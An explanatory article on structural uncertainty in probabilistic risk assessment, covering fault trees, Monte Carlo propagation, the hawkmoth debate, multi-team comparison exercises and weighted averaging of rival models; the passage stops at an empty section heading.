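# Model structure uncertainty in risk assessment: what parameter propagation leaves out

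## What a risk model contains and where it can be wrong

Risk assessment means working out how an activity could cause harm, how probable the harm is and how large it would be. Engineers developed its quantitative form largely for nuclear power plants and space missions, and analysts now also use it for oil platforms, surgery and computer security. A quantitative assessment is based on a risk model, an explicit account of how harm could occur, with probabilities and sizes of loss. Both the numbers in a risk model and its structure can be wrong. The structure consists of the events the model lists, the causal links between them and the equations that relate them. Model structure uncertainty means not knowing which structure is right. It is harder to quantify than uncertainty about the numbers because the usual calculation assumes a single structure.

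### Three questions

The most widely used definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They describe a risk analysis as answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer to the first question is a scenario. A scenario, its probability and its consequence make up a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of triplets.

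Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence". A certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives give the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. They also pointed out that a scenario is a category. The scenario "pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the same event is counted twice in the total.

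### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts seldom have records that directly give the probability of a rare accident scenario, so they calculate it from parts of the scenario that do have records. They use two kinds of diagram, both central to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

An event tree starts from an initial failure and follows what happens next, branching each time a safety system works or fails. Consider an imaginary plant in which a main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average. Emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. If it does, the fuel melts, and one time in 10 the containment building lets radioactive material escape. Multiplying along each branch gives the frequency of each ending:

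| After the pipe breaks | Ending | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | No melting | 0.00099 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | Melted fuel, no release | 0.000009 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | Release | 0.000001 |

A fault tree supplies the "one time in 100". It starts from the unwanted event, here the failure of emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough on its own, and a single power supply. Cooling fails if the power fails OR if pump A AND pump B both fail. If each pump has a 5% chance of failing, and the two fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the power supply fails 0.75% of the time, the total is just under 1%. The great attraction of the method is that it can produce this figure even if nobody has seen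 the whole system fail.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in such figures. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness. Each face of a fair die has a 1/6 chance of coming up, but the result of any one roll is unknown. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded and therefore what the chances are. Paté-Cornell (2025) gives this example in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, and the same distinction applies to the pumps. Even if the failure rate were known to be exactly 5%, no one could be sure that a pump would start tonight. But the rate may really be 2% or 10%, because failures are rare and the records are short. More data would narrow that range but would not remove the randomness.

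Some of the people who did most to establish the distinction between randomness and lack of knowledge regarded it as a convenience. The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis wrote that there is "only one kind of uncertainty", which comes from not knowing whether a proposition is true. The decision theorist Robert Winkler thought the distinction fundamentally flawed but useful for modelling complex systems. Flage, Aven and colleagues cite both men in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*. The distinction is useful because event trees and fault trees already express the randomness, which leaves analysts to judge how far to trust the trees.

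### Parameters, structure and completeness

The NRC's handbook on that question goes by its number, NUREG-1855. In its current revision, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, divide epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. ("PRA" stands for probabilistic risk assessment.)

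Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of the numbers in a given risk model, such as a pump's failure rate, the frequency of pipe breaks or the chance that an operator makes a mistake. Analysts express it by giving each number a probability distribution instead of a single value.

Model uncertainty, as the NRC uses the term, arises where several modelling approaches could represent some aspect of the plant and none is clearly more correct than the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2016), in *Model Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, use the more exact term "model structure uncertainty" for doubt about the form of the model rather than its inputs. Structure uncertainty, as it is called from here on, covers the events in the model, their causal links, their dependences and the equations.

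As a simple example, Drouin and colleagues note that analysts may not know whether a system needs one pump or two to do its job in a particular accident. In the fault tree above, one pump was enough, so an AND gate joined the two pump failures. If the job takes both pumps, the gate becomes an OR, and the chance of losing the pumping function rises from 0.25% to 9.75%, even though every failure rate stays the same. The chance that the whole cooling system fails rises from about 1% to about 10.4%, and the yearly frequency of a release rises from one in a million to roughly one in 96,000.

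Such a choice can go unnoticed in many parts of a large assessment. In a 1983 analysis of earthquake risk at a nuclear plant, Borgonovo and colleagues find structure uncertainty in the curve that gives the frequency of ground shaking of each strength, the curves that link shaking to the failure of each component, and the way the component curves combine. The plant logic, which lists the component failures that together would melt the core, could also be wrong, but the 1983 analysts did not consider that possibility.

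Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, a plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have skipped accidents during shutdown. Drouin and colleagues recommend addressing these omissions by extending the model or calculating an upper bound on the missing risk. Neither method works for scenarios nobody has thought of, and the NRC relies on measures such as safety margins to protect against those.

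The line between parameters and structure is not sharp, as Drouin and colleagues concede, and an analyst can sometimes rewrite a structural question as a numerical one. For example, the number of pumps required could be an input with the value 1 or 2 and a probability for each. But somebody has to think of the alternative and build it into the model before any calculation can include it.

### How propagation works

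The standard treatment of parameter uncertainty is propagation, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives every uncertain input a distribution, which for the pumps might centre on 5% and range from 1% to 15%. A computer draws one value for each input, runs the risk model on those values and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times with new draws. The results form a distribution, from which the analyst calculates a mean and a range. The sampling error of the mean is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the error. Aven and Zio (2010), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, write the procedure as Z = G(X), where Z is the quantity of interest, X is the set of inputs, which changes from run to run, and G is the model, which stays the same.

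Even with G fixed, the draws need some care. If the failure rates of both pumps come from the same records, a rate that is too low for pump A is too low for pump B as well, and each run must use one drawn value for both. NUREG-1855 calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Its effect follows from a basic identity: the mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Take a mean failure probability of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Separate draws put the average chance of losing both pumps at 0.25%, while shared draws put it at 0.5%, twice as high. (A flood that disables both pumps at once is a different matter, and the fault tree needs a separate event for it.)

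### Pathways and rival models

Suppose an assessment of a site gives two figures for the yearly probability of a serious release, 2% and 3%. The right way to combine them depends on what they describe.

They may belong to two pathways. A pathway is one sequence of events from a source of danger to a harm, and several pathways can be real at once. For example, if fire has a 2% chance of causing a release each year and flooding has an independent 3% chance, the probability of a year with no release is 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506, and the yearly risk of a release is 4.94%.

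The figures may instead come from rival models, which estimate the same quantity in different ways. Suppose flooding is the only danger, and two hydrologists have modelled the same river differently. One model gives a flood risk of 2% and the other 3%. If both models deserve equal weight, the combined estimate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 3% = 2.5%.

Combining the rival models as if they were pathways raises the estimate from 2.5% to 4.94%, which is higher than either hydrologist thinks possible. Averaging fire and flood as if they were rival models lowers the estimate from 4.94% to 2.5%. That is less than the risk from flooding alone, so adding a second way for the site to fail appears to reduce the risk. Both errors grow as the number of pathways or models increases. Ten independent pathways at 2% each give a yearly risk of 18.3%, whereas ten rival models that all give 2% leave the estimate at 2%.

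A useful test is whether both accounts could be fully true at once. Fire and flooding can both threaten a site, but two models that give different flood frequencies for the same river cannot both be right. In practice the two cases often occur together, and the competing models should then be averaged within their pathway before the pathways are combined. If the yearly risk from fire is 2%, and two equally credible models put flooding at 1% and 5%, the flood estimate is 3% and the total is again 4.94%. This total assumes that fire and flooding are independent. It would be 3% if every fire came in a year that also had a release from flooding, and 5% if the two never struck in the same year.

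### From the Reactor Safety Study to model uncertainty

Reactor designers traditionally planned for a short list of worst credible accidents, assuming that a plant able to withstand those could withstand any credible accident. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how probable accidents were, and in 1972 it turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Rasmussen's proposal to calculate and add up the probabilities of a very large number of chains of component failures. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

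Rasmussen's team combined the probabilities of the different routes to a core melt and got a total of about one melt in 20,000 years of operation per reactor. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a chance of one in 200 per year. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way. It admitted that it could not prove its list of accidents was complete, though it thought a significant omission was unlikely. Aven and Zio see the lasting discovery as the finding that the accidents on the designers' list need not be the ones that dominate the risk.

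The study was harshly criticized, in large part for that factor of five. The NRC commissioned a review from a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, published as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the error bounds were "greatly understated", in the words of the NRC's summary. A more sympathetic assessment, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. An estimate of risk can therefore be too high and still have its uncertainty greatly understated. The Commission disavowed the study's executive summary, and by the NRC's account the work would have become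 irrelevant if a major reactor accident had not revived interest in it.

Model uncertainty became a separate subject around 1990. NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 reassessment of severe accident risks, included several alternative models, each with a weight. Over the next few years, Apostolakis, Enrico Zio and others wrote a series of papers on uncertainty about the model itself, which Borgonovo and colleagues cite as sources for the concept. Practice has changed more slowly. Aven and Zio reported in 2010 that researchers were still looking for an effective and accepted way to handle uncertainty about model structure, long after the methods for input uncertainty had matured. In 2017, Drouin and colleagues still described the typical response to a modelling uncertainty as choosing one approach and building the risk model on it.

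## Why varying the inputs cannot reveal a wrong structure

An analyst who settles on one modelling approach and then propagates the input uncertainty gets a distribution of results. That distribution can look like a complete account of the uncertainty, but it covers only what remains after the analyst has taken the structure for granted. Write Y for the quantity of interest, such as the yearly probability of a release, and M for the risk model. The argument against relying on propagation alone has four steps:

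1. Propagation gives the distribution of Y on the condition that M is right, or p(Y | M) for short.
2. A decision depends on the distribution of Y without that condition, p(Y).
3. Coincidence aside, the two are the same only if the analyst is certain of M, or if every credible alternative to M would give the same distribution.
4. Running M cannot establish either of these things, because every run uses the same structure.

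Bani-Mustafa, Pedroni and colleagues stress in *A hierarchical tree-based decision making approach for assessing the relative trustworthiness* that the results of a risk assessment depend on background knowledge, including assumptions, past data and expert judgement. Few people dispute this, but it is easily overlooked. For example, analysts often add a plant's flood risk to its earthquake risk, although the two figures come from separate models with different amounts of knowledge behind them. The total depends on the knowledge behind both models but doesn't show which figure is less well supported.

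Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that real-world decisions are more robust when they rest on the best estimate of real-world quantities rather than on an optimal answer from an imperfect simulation. People living near a plant face the actual risk, which may differ from the simulated one.

The fourth step needs a qualification. Analysts can and do find structural errors by comparing a model's results with recorded events, but they seldom have enough records of rare disasters to do this. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, call experimental validation of high-impact, low-probability risks virtually impossible. Wide input ranges can even make an error harder to find, because a wrong model then fits more of the possible observations.

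### The two safeguards example

Suppose that harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail when the plant needs them. Each fails with probability 0.01. Two risk models agree on that and disagree about how the failures are related:

- **Model A** treats the failures as independent. The probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.
- **Model B** includes a shared cause, such as a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both. When one safeguard fails, the other also fails in 10% of cases. The probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

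Now suppose each input is uncertain and has a lognormal distribution, a common choice for failure rates, with a 95th percentile three times its median. A safeguard's failure probability then has a median of 0.01 and a 95th percentile of 0.03. When the analyst multiplies two such inputs that move together, as they should when both come from the same records, the 95th percentile of the product is 3 × 3 = 9 times its median. If the analyst draws them independently, the factor is only 3^√2, or about 4.7, because two high values seldom come up in the same run.

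| Risk model | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, inputs drawn separately | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.00047 |
| A, inputs moving together | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| B, inputs drawn separately | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0047 |

Both of model A's 95th percentiles lie below model B's central value. An analyst who uses model A with separate draws will see a result above 0.001 in fewer than 1% of runs, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that a risk that high is very unlikely.

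More runs do not show whether model A is right. They only reduce the sampling error around its mean, which is 0.00016 with separate draws. More data on each safeguard do not help either, since both models already use a 1% failure rate for each one. The analyst could know both rates exactly and still not know whether the answer is 0.0001 or 0.001. The relevant evidence would be records of occasions when both safeguards had to operate, or an inspection for shared parts, power supplies and crews.

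An analyst who suspects a shared cause might keep model A and widen its inputs. To bring the 95th percentile up to 0.001 with separate draws, each safeguard's 95th percentile would have to be about five times its median. That range would misrepresent the records on the individual safeguards and lead to poor choices of remedy. Halving both failure rates cuts the risk to a quarter in model A, but only to a half in model B if the shared cause still accounts for 10% of failures. Hiring separate maintenance crews does nothing to reduce the risk in model A but could reduce it almost tenfold in model B.

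Bani-Mustafa and colleagues give a real example of this by comparing two models of the system that removes leftover heat from a nuclear reactor. One was an ordinary fault tree. The other followed the physical wear of the components and included dependences between their failures. They scored both models on their data, assumptions and level of detail, and rated the second as more trustworthy, largely because of the dependences and the wear. Sampling from the fault tree's failure rates would not have added either feature.

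### The missing variance

A standard identity, the law of total variance, makes the gap exact:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

Var(Y | M) is the variance of the result within one model, and E[Y | M] is that model's mean. The total variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means, with each model weighted by its probability. Propagation through model A estimates only Var(Y | A) and E[Y | A]. It does not estimate the models' probabilities or the mean and variance of any other model, so the variance between the means remains unknown.

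In the two safeguards example with separate draws, suppose that A and B deserve equal weight. The calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Within model A | 0.000000035 | 0.00019 |
| Within model B | 0.0000035 | 0.0019 |
| Average within the models | 0.0000018 | – |
| Between the models' means | 0.0000005 | 0.0007 |
| Total | 0.0000023 | 0.0015 |

Model A's variance is about 1.5% of the total, so someone who used only model A would report a standard deviation one-eighth of the correct one. The difference between the two models' means accounts for about a fifth of the total variance. Most of the rest is input uncertainty in model B, which nobody propagated because nobody ran model B. The result does not depend much on weighting the models equally. Even if model B gets a weight of only 10%, the total standard deviation is still four times model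 A's.

A single model can understate or overstate the total uncertainty. An analyst who used only model B would report a standard deviation of 0.0019, more than the total of 0.0015. The analyst cannot tell from one model's runs whether they understate or overstate the total. The formula covers only the models on the list, so a third structure that nobody has thought of adds nothing to either term.

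### The fish pond

Model B differs from model A in an obvious way that a careful analyst would probably think of. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) presents a thought experiment in which the structural error is so small that it seems harmless. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, can calculate the future because it knows the laws and the present state of the world exactly. In the thought experiment, the demon has two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but not the exact starting state, and the Freshman knows neither.

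They all forecast the number of fish in a pond. Let r be the fish population as a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman calculates next week's value as

4r(1 − r)

and the true value is

(1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1.

Over one week the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005. The difference is largest when r is about 0.853, where the Freshman's formula gives 0.500 and the true one gives 0.495.

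The pond is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting value soon grow large and a single forecast is useless. Both apprentices therefore use the standard method of propagating the uncertainty in the starting value. They take 1,024 starting values consistent with their measurements, run each one forward and count how many end up in each of 32 equal intervals. This works for the Senior Apprentice. The forecast becomes vaguer with time, but the probabilities remain as good as the measurements allow.

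The Freshman's forecast resembles the Senior's after two and four weeks, but by week eight the two hardly overlap. The Freshman then gives high probabilities to events that do not happen and low probabilities to those that do. Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At week eight, the Freshman's probabilities were close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as badly wrong as in the original run.

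Stopping at four weeks, when the forecasts still look alike, is not safe either. Suppose the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead, at odds that match the forecast. Nine gamblers, who know nothing the Freshman doesn't, start with £1,000 each. Every round, each bets a tenth of their money on outcomes within a fixed range of forecast probability. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they started with. In 2,048 repeats in which the casino began with £1 million, most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted more than 40. In another variation, the forecast fails even though the Freshman knows the exact starting value, so better inputs would not have fixed it.

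Frigg and colleagues concluded that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model (one whose output is not proportional to its input) compromises the model's ability to give probabilities that are fit for decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting state. They also want to shift the burden of proof to anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction, who would first have to argue that small structural errors will not spoil the predictions.

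### How far the fish pond generalises

The case for generality relies on a mathematical property called structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour unchanged. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues infer that nobody should assume that a complex model is structurally stable. They concede that the step from there to failed forecasts is a plausibility argument rather than a rigorous proof.

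Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reject that inference. A system is structurally unstable if even one of its close neighbours behaves in a qualitatively different way, however small the difference in the forecast and however slowly it grows. The solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it very well. The usual definition does not apply to the Freshman's equation, because it covers only equations that also run backwards. In the pond, values of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84 the following week, so 0.84 has no unique earlier value.

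Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the two fish equations are close, because the largest one-week difference is too easy to keep small. They prove that one can add any bounded function to the Freshman's equation and keep the one-week error below any chosen limit by scaling the function down enough. Some of the resulting equations will diverge wildly from the original and others will track it forever, so finding one that diverges is unsurprising and would matter only if modellers typically made errors of that sort. In another paper, Frigg's group printed a slightly different version of the true equation and again gave the largest one-week difference as 0.005, when it was really 0.04. Nabergall and colleagues take this mistake as a sign of how poorly the largest one-week difference measures closeness.

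Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case as an argument by analogy from the pond to the climate, and look for differences that weaken the analogy. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) criticize the same argument in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*. One difference they point out, which Nabergall and colleagues repeat in an earlier version of their paper, is that a weather forecast starts from today's state, whereas a climate projection concerns long-run averages under changed conditions. The pond example gives this reply some support, because the two forecasts look alike again by weeks 16 and 32, though Frigg and colleagues warn against expecting that in general.

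Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits its probability forecasts in principle. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that the two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Both accept that structural error can be a real worry in particular cases, but they disagree about how common those cases are and how structural stability is relevant. Lam adds that Smale's theorem leaves open whether some classes of climate model are stable.

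The critics have the stronger argument about generality, since a theorem about the existence of unstable systems cannot establish how often a forecast will fail. But they also provide some of the best evidence that varying the inputs can miss a structural error. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European weather centre forecast that it would reach New York, while its US counterpart forecast that it would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues attribute this disagreement more to small structural differences between the models than to uncertainty about the starting state. They also mention the hole in the ozone layer, which models cannot produce without the chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds, however much the starting values are varied.

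The dispute over the hawkmoth effect is about very small errors in chaotic systems. Most fault trees are not chaotic, and the structural errors that matter in them are seldom small. Going from model A to model B, for example, adds a causal link and multiplies the answer by ten. The argument against relying on propagation therefore holds without a general hawkmoth effect, as long as credible structures sometimes give materially different answers. Analysts can find out whether they do in a given case by building more than one.

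### Is structure only another parameter?

One might object that the contrast between inputs and structure is artificial, since an analyst can treat even the number of pumps a system needs as an uncertain input. The analyst could propagate the structure along with everything else by adding a switch that selects model A or model B in each run, or could nest both models inside a larger one. In the two safeguards example, let c be the probability that one safeguard fails given that the other has failed. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 × c. Setting c = 0.01 gives model A, setting c = 0.1 gives model B, and a distribution for c that spans these values covers both models and everything in between.

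The statistician David Draper defended this approach in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995). He criticized the habit of picking one best structure and then treating it as certain. His remedy, which he calls model expansion, is to enlarge the chosen model in ways the context makes plausible, put probabilities on the enlarged part, and carry them through to the prediction.

The objection is right that a switch is mathematically an input like any other. Once an alternative is in the model, Monte Carlo simulation can handle it, and the law of total variance applies to the whole calculation. Expansion can also be better than a choice between two extremes, because a real plant may well have a value of c such as 0.03, which neither A nor B represents.

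But somebody still has to think of the alternatives. The Freshman could have included the true equation among the possibilities by treating ε as an uncertain input, but would first have had to know the form of the missing term. Varying the 4 in 4r(1 − r) would not have been enough, because no value gives a curve of the right shape. Frigg and colleagues point out more generally that when the structure is wrong, no set of parameter values will make the model perfect. The theorem that Nabergall and colleagues use against the fish pond example also makes this harder for the expander. If endlessly many terms would each change the equation only slightly, no list of switches can include them all.

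The new input also needs a distribution. An analyst can base the distribution for a pump's failure rate on how often similar pumps have failed. But records of individual safeguards contain no information about c, and there may be no records at all for a switch between two theories of an accident. If there are none, the switch's probabilities come from expert judgement, and the answer can depend heavily on them. The expanded model can also have the wrong structure. In the safeguards example, the version with c still assumes that harm requires both safeguards to fail, so including a fire that bypasses both would require another expansion.

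### When separate teams model the same hazard

One way to study how much structural choices matter in practice is to have several teams assess the same hazard separately. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe a European exercise of this kind, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from research institutes, consultancies, a university and a safety regulator analysed one ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams visited the site, worked from the same documents and shared the answers to their questions.

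Six of the teams estimated accident frequencies for a common list of 11 accidents, though not every team covered all of them. (The seventh team counted the independent barriers that would have to fail.) For some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. Many of the reasons were mundane. In the analysis of one pipeline, the length of pipe that the teams considered ranged from 10 metres to 1,000. For another pipe, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year and others assumed continuous use. The organizers then fixed the lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. Five of the accidents illustrate the effect:

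| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest estimate, first round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of a ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of a truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

After the recalculation, seven of the 11 accidents had a spread of a factor of 100 or less. The truck's unloading arm had by far the largest spread because the teams structured their models differently. One team split the failure into four possible causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published data existed only for the mechanical break, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses dominated its result. It estimated about one failure in 500 years, while no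 other team's estimate was higher than one in 160,000 years. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but there was no way to check in the exercise whether the team had overestimated those causes or the others had underestimated them.

Estimates of the consequences varied too. After a rupture of a pressurized tank, the distance within which the gas could kill at least 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank spilling onto water, it ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams' estimates of the share of ammonia that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. The teams also interpreted a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the entire contents escaped at once, some that the outer concrete wall held the liquid in, and one that 40% of the roof broke. Lauridsen and colleagues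 gave the scenario's definition their highest rating for importance to the final uncertainty. For the plant as a whole, the number of people affected by an accident with a frequency of once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000.

These spreads reflect differences in data and in how the teams interpreted the task, as well as differences in model structure. Lauridsen and colleagues could quantify only the parameter differences, because the teams' models contained such different sets of events that nobody could run them on identical inputs to isolate the effect of structure. The teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least probable, so a single model may be a better guide to priorities than to the absolute level of risk.

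Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team gave an estimate and an error range. The individual ranges were much narrower than the spread of estimates across the teams. We would expect this if each team had considered the uncertainty within its own model but ignored the other models it could have built, though overconfidence about the inputs would produce the same pattern. Assessments of risks other than chemical plants can also disagree sharply, as two large US studies of earthquake hazard did.

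The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran similar exercises on radioactive contamination of fruit. Linkov and Burmistrov (2003), in *Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers*, compared the predictions for three scenarios. Where the modellers found the description of a scenario unclear, their first predictions differed by as much as seven orders of magnitude. After several meetings about the assumptions, the differences shrank to between one and three orders of magnitude, depending on the scenario. In Monte Carlo simulations, parameter uncertainty contributed a little over one order of magnitude. An analyst who had run only one model with uncertain inputs would have missed most of the initial disagreement. Linkov and Burmistrov attribute the largest share of it to the modellers' interpretations and approximations. Some of the later agreement was a real gain, because it came from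 settling what the question was, but agreement reached in meetings is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

Measurements provide a stronger test for some parts of a risk model. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 teams modelled experimental ammonia releases from the 1980s and 1990s, so the organizers could compare the results with recorded gas concentrations. No such measurements exist for quantities like the frequency of an accident that has never happened, so the main option there is to compare models with each other. But according to *Radionuclides in fruit systems*, a later study from the IAEA fruit group, each independent model takes so much work to develop and calibrate that analysts do not generally apply several to the same problem.

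## Listing rival models and giving them weights

An analyst who has built more than one risk model needs a way to combine the results. The alternative-hypotheses approach, which Apostolakis set out in 1990 and developed with Zio, treats each rival model as a hypothesis with a probability. The analysts list the models they find plausible, M₁, M₂ and so on. They judge how well the evidence supports each one and express the judgement as a weight, p(Mᵢ), with the weights adding up to 1. They then run every model with its own input uncertainty and combine the results:

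p(y) = Σ p(y | Mᵢ) p(Mᵢ)

The probability of an outcome y is thus a weighted average of the probabilities that the models give it.

Zio and Apostolakis (1996), in *Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts*, applied the approach to underground repositories for high-level radioactive waste. The distances and periods are so large that nobody can fully test the models, so experts have to judge their validity. The case study concerned groundwater in unsaturated, fractured tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash. Water can seep slowly through the pores of this rock or run quickly down its fractures, and a model's treatment of the two routes affects how soon it predicts that contaminants will escape. Zio and Apostolakis gave the formula a modest role, as a tool for sensitivity analysis that would give experts insight into the models and help structure their discussion.

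Analysts often choose weights by informal argument. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of the risk that a power grid's frequency strays too far from its normal value, gives a physics-based model a weight of 0.60 and an analytical model 0.40. The first gets more weight because it represents the physics directly and needs no bias correction, while the second serves as an independent check. These are sensible reasons to prefer the physics-based model, but they do not explain why its weight is 0.60 rather than 0.75.

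Trustworthiness scores, like those for the two reactor models in the previous section, are more systematic. *A Hierarchical Tree-Based Decision Making Approach for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Risk* (Bani-Mustafa, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) bases them on items that an analyst can count or inspect, such as the numbers of equations and dependences. But a model with twice its rival's score is not necessarily twice as likely to be right, so someone still has to decide how to turn the scores into weights.

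### The two safeguards example with weights

Suppose that experts find little sign of a shared cause and give model A, with independent failures, a weight of 0.8 and model B a weight of 0.2. With every input fixed at its central value, the combined probability that both safeguards fail is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00028

or about one in 3,600. Model B has a fifth of the weight but contributes 71% of the estimate. If the experts gave it 0.1 or 0.3 instead, the answer would be 0.00019 or 0.00037, so a disagreement that they might think minor changes the estimate by about a third.

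The average risk is 0.00028, a figure that neither model gives. The full result is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.0001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.001. The average would pass a safety limit of 0.0005, despite a one-in-five chance that the actual risk was twice the limit.

Input uncertainty widens the peaks and can merge them. If each input's 95th percentile is twice its median, a graph on a logarithmic scale still has two peaks. If it is three times the median, as in the previous section, the smaller peak merges into the slope of the larger one, and the mean rises to about 0.00044. Even a graph of the whole distribution may therefore fail to show that the models disagree, which is a good reason to report each model's result and weight alongside the average.

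If the weights are right, the average is the right probability for a single occasion on which the plant needs both safeguards, but it can mislead over many occasions. Over 1,000 occasions, model A gives a 9.5% chance of at least one double failure and model B gives 63.2%, for a weighted average of 20.3%. Applying the average probability of 0.00028 to every occasion instead gives 24.4%. This figure is too high because it assumes that the plant could have a shared cause on some occasions and not on others, when it either has one throughout or never does. The analyst should therefore calculate the answer to the whole question under each model, then take the weighted average of those answers.

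### Two conditions on the list

The formula applies the law of total probability, so the models must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Earthquake specialists have examined these two conditions most closely, because their hazard studies routinely combine many weighted models in branching diagrams called logic trees. According to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, part of the manual for a widely used hazard program, these specialists generally agree on both conditions but have argued since 2005 about what the weights mean.

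The conditions are easier to agree on than to meet. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) questioned whether practical studies could meet both. Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn subtitled a 2011 paper on the subject "Summing up to one is not enough". Scaling a set of scores to add up to 1 does not make them probabilities.

The safeguards example shows how easily a list can break the first condition. Suppose the analyst adds a model C, in which a shared power supply links the two failures. A plant can have both this problem and the shared maintenance crew in model B, so averaging B and C would repeat the mistake of averaging fire and flood. To make the models exclusive, the analyst would have to redefine them as "crew only", "power supply only", "both" and "neither". With ten possible shared causes, the list would need 1,024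 models, one for each combination.

The second condition is even harder to meet. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 1, so they leave no probability for a weaker shared cause or for a fire that bypasses both safeguards. In *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and colleagues address this kind of gap by quantifying the uncertainty the scenarios leave out and calculating bounds instead of a single probability.

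### What a weight means

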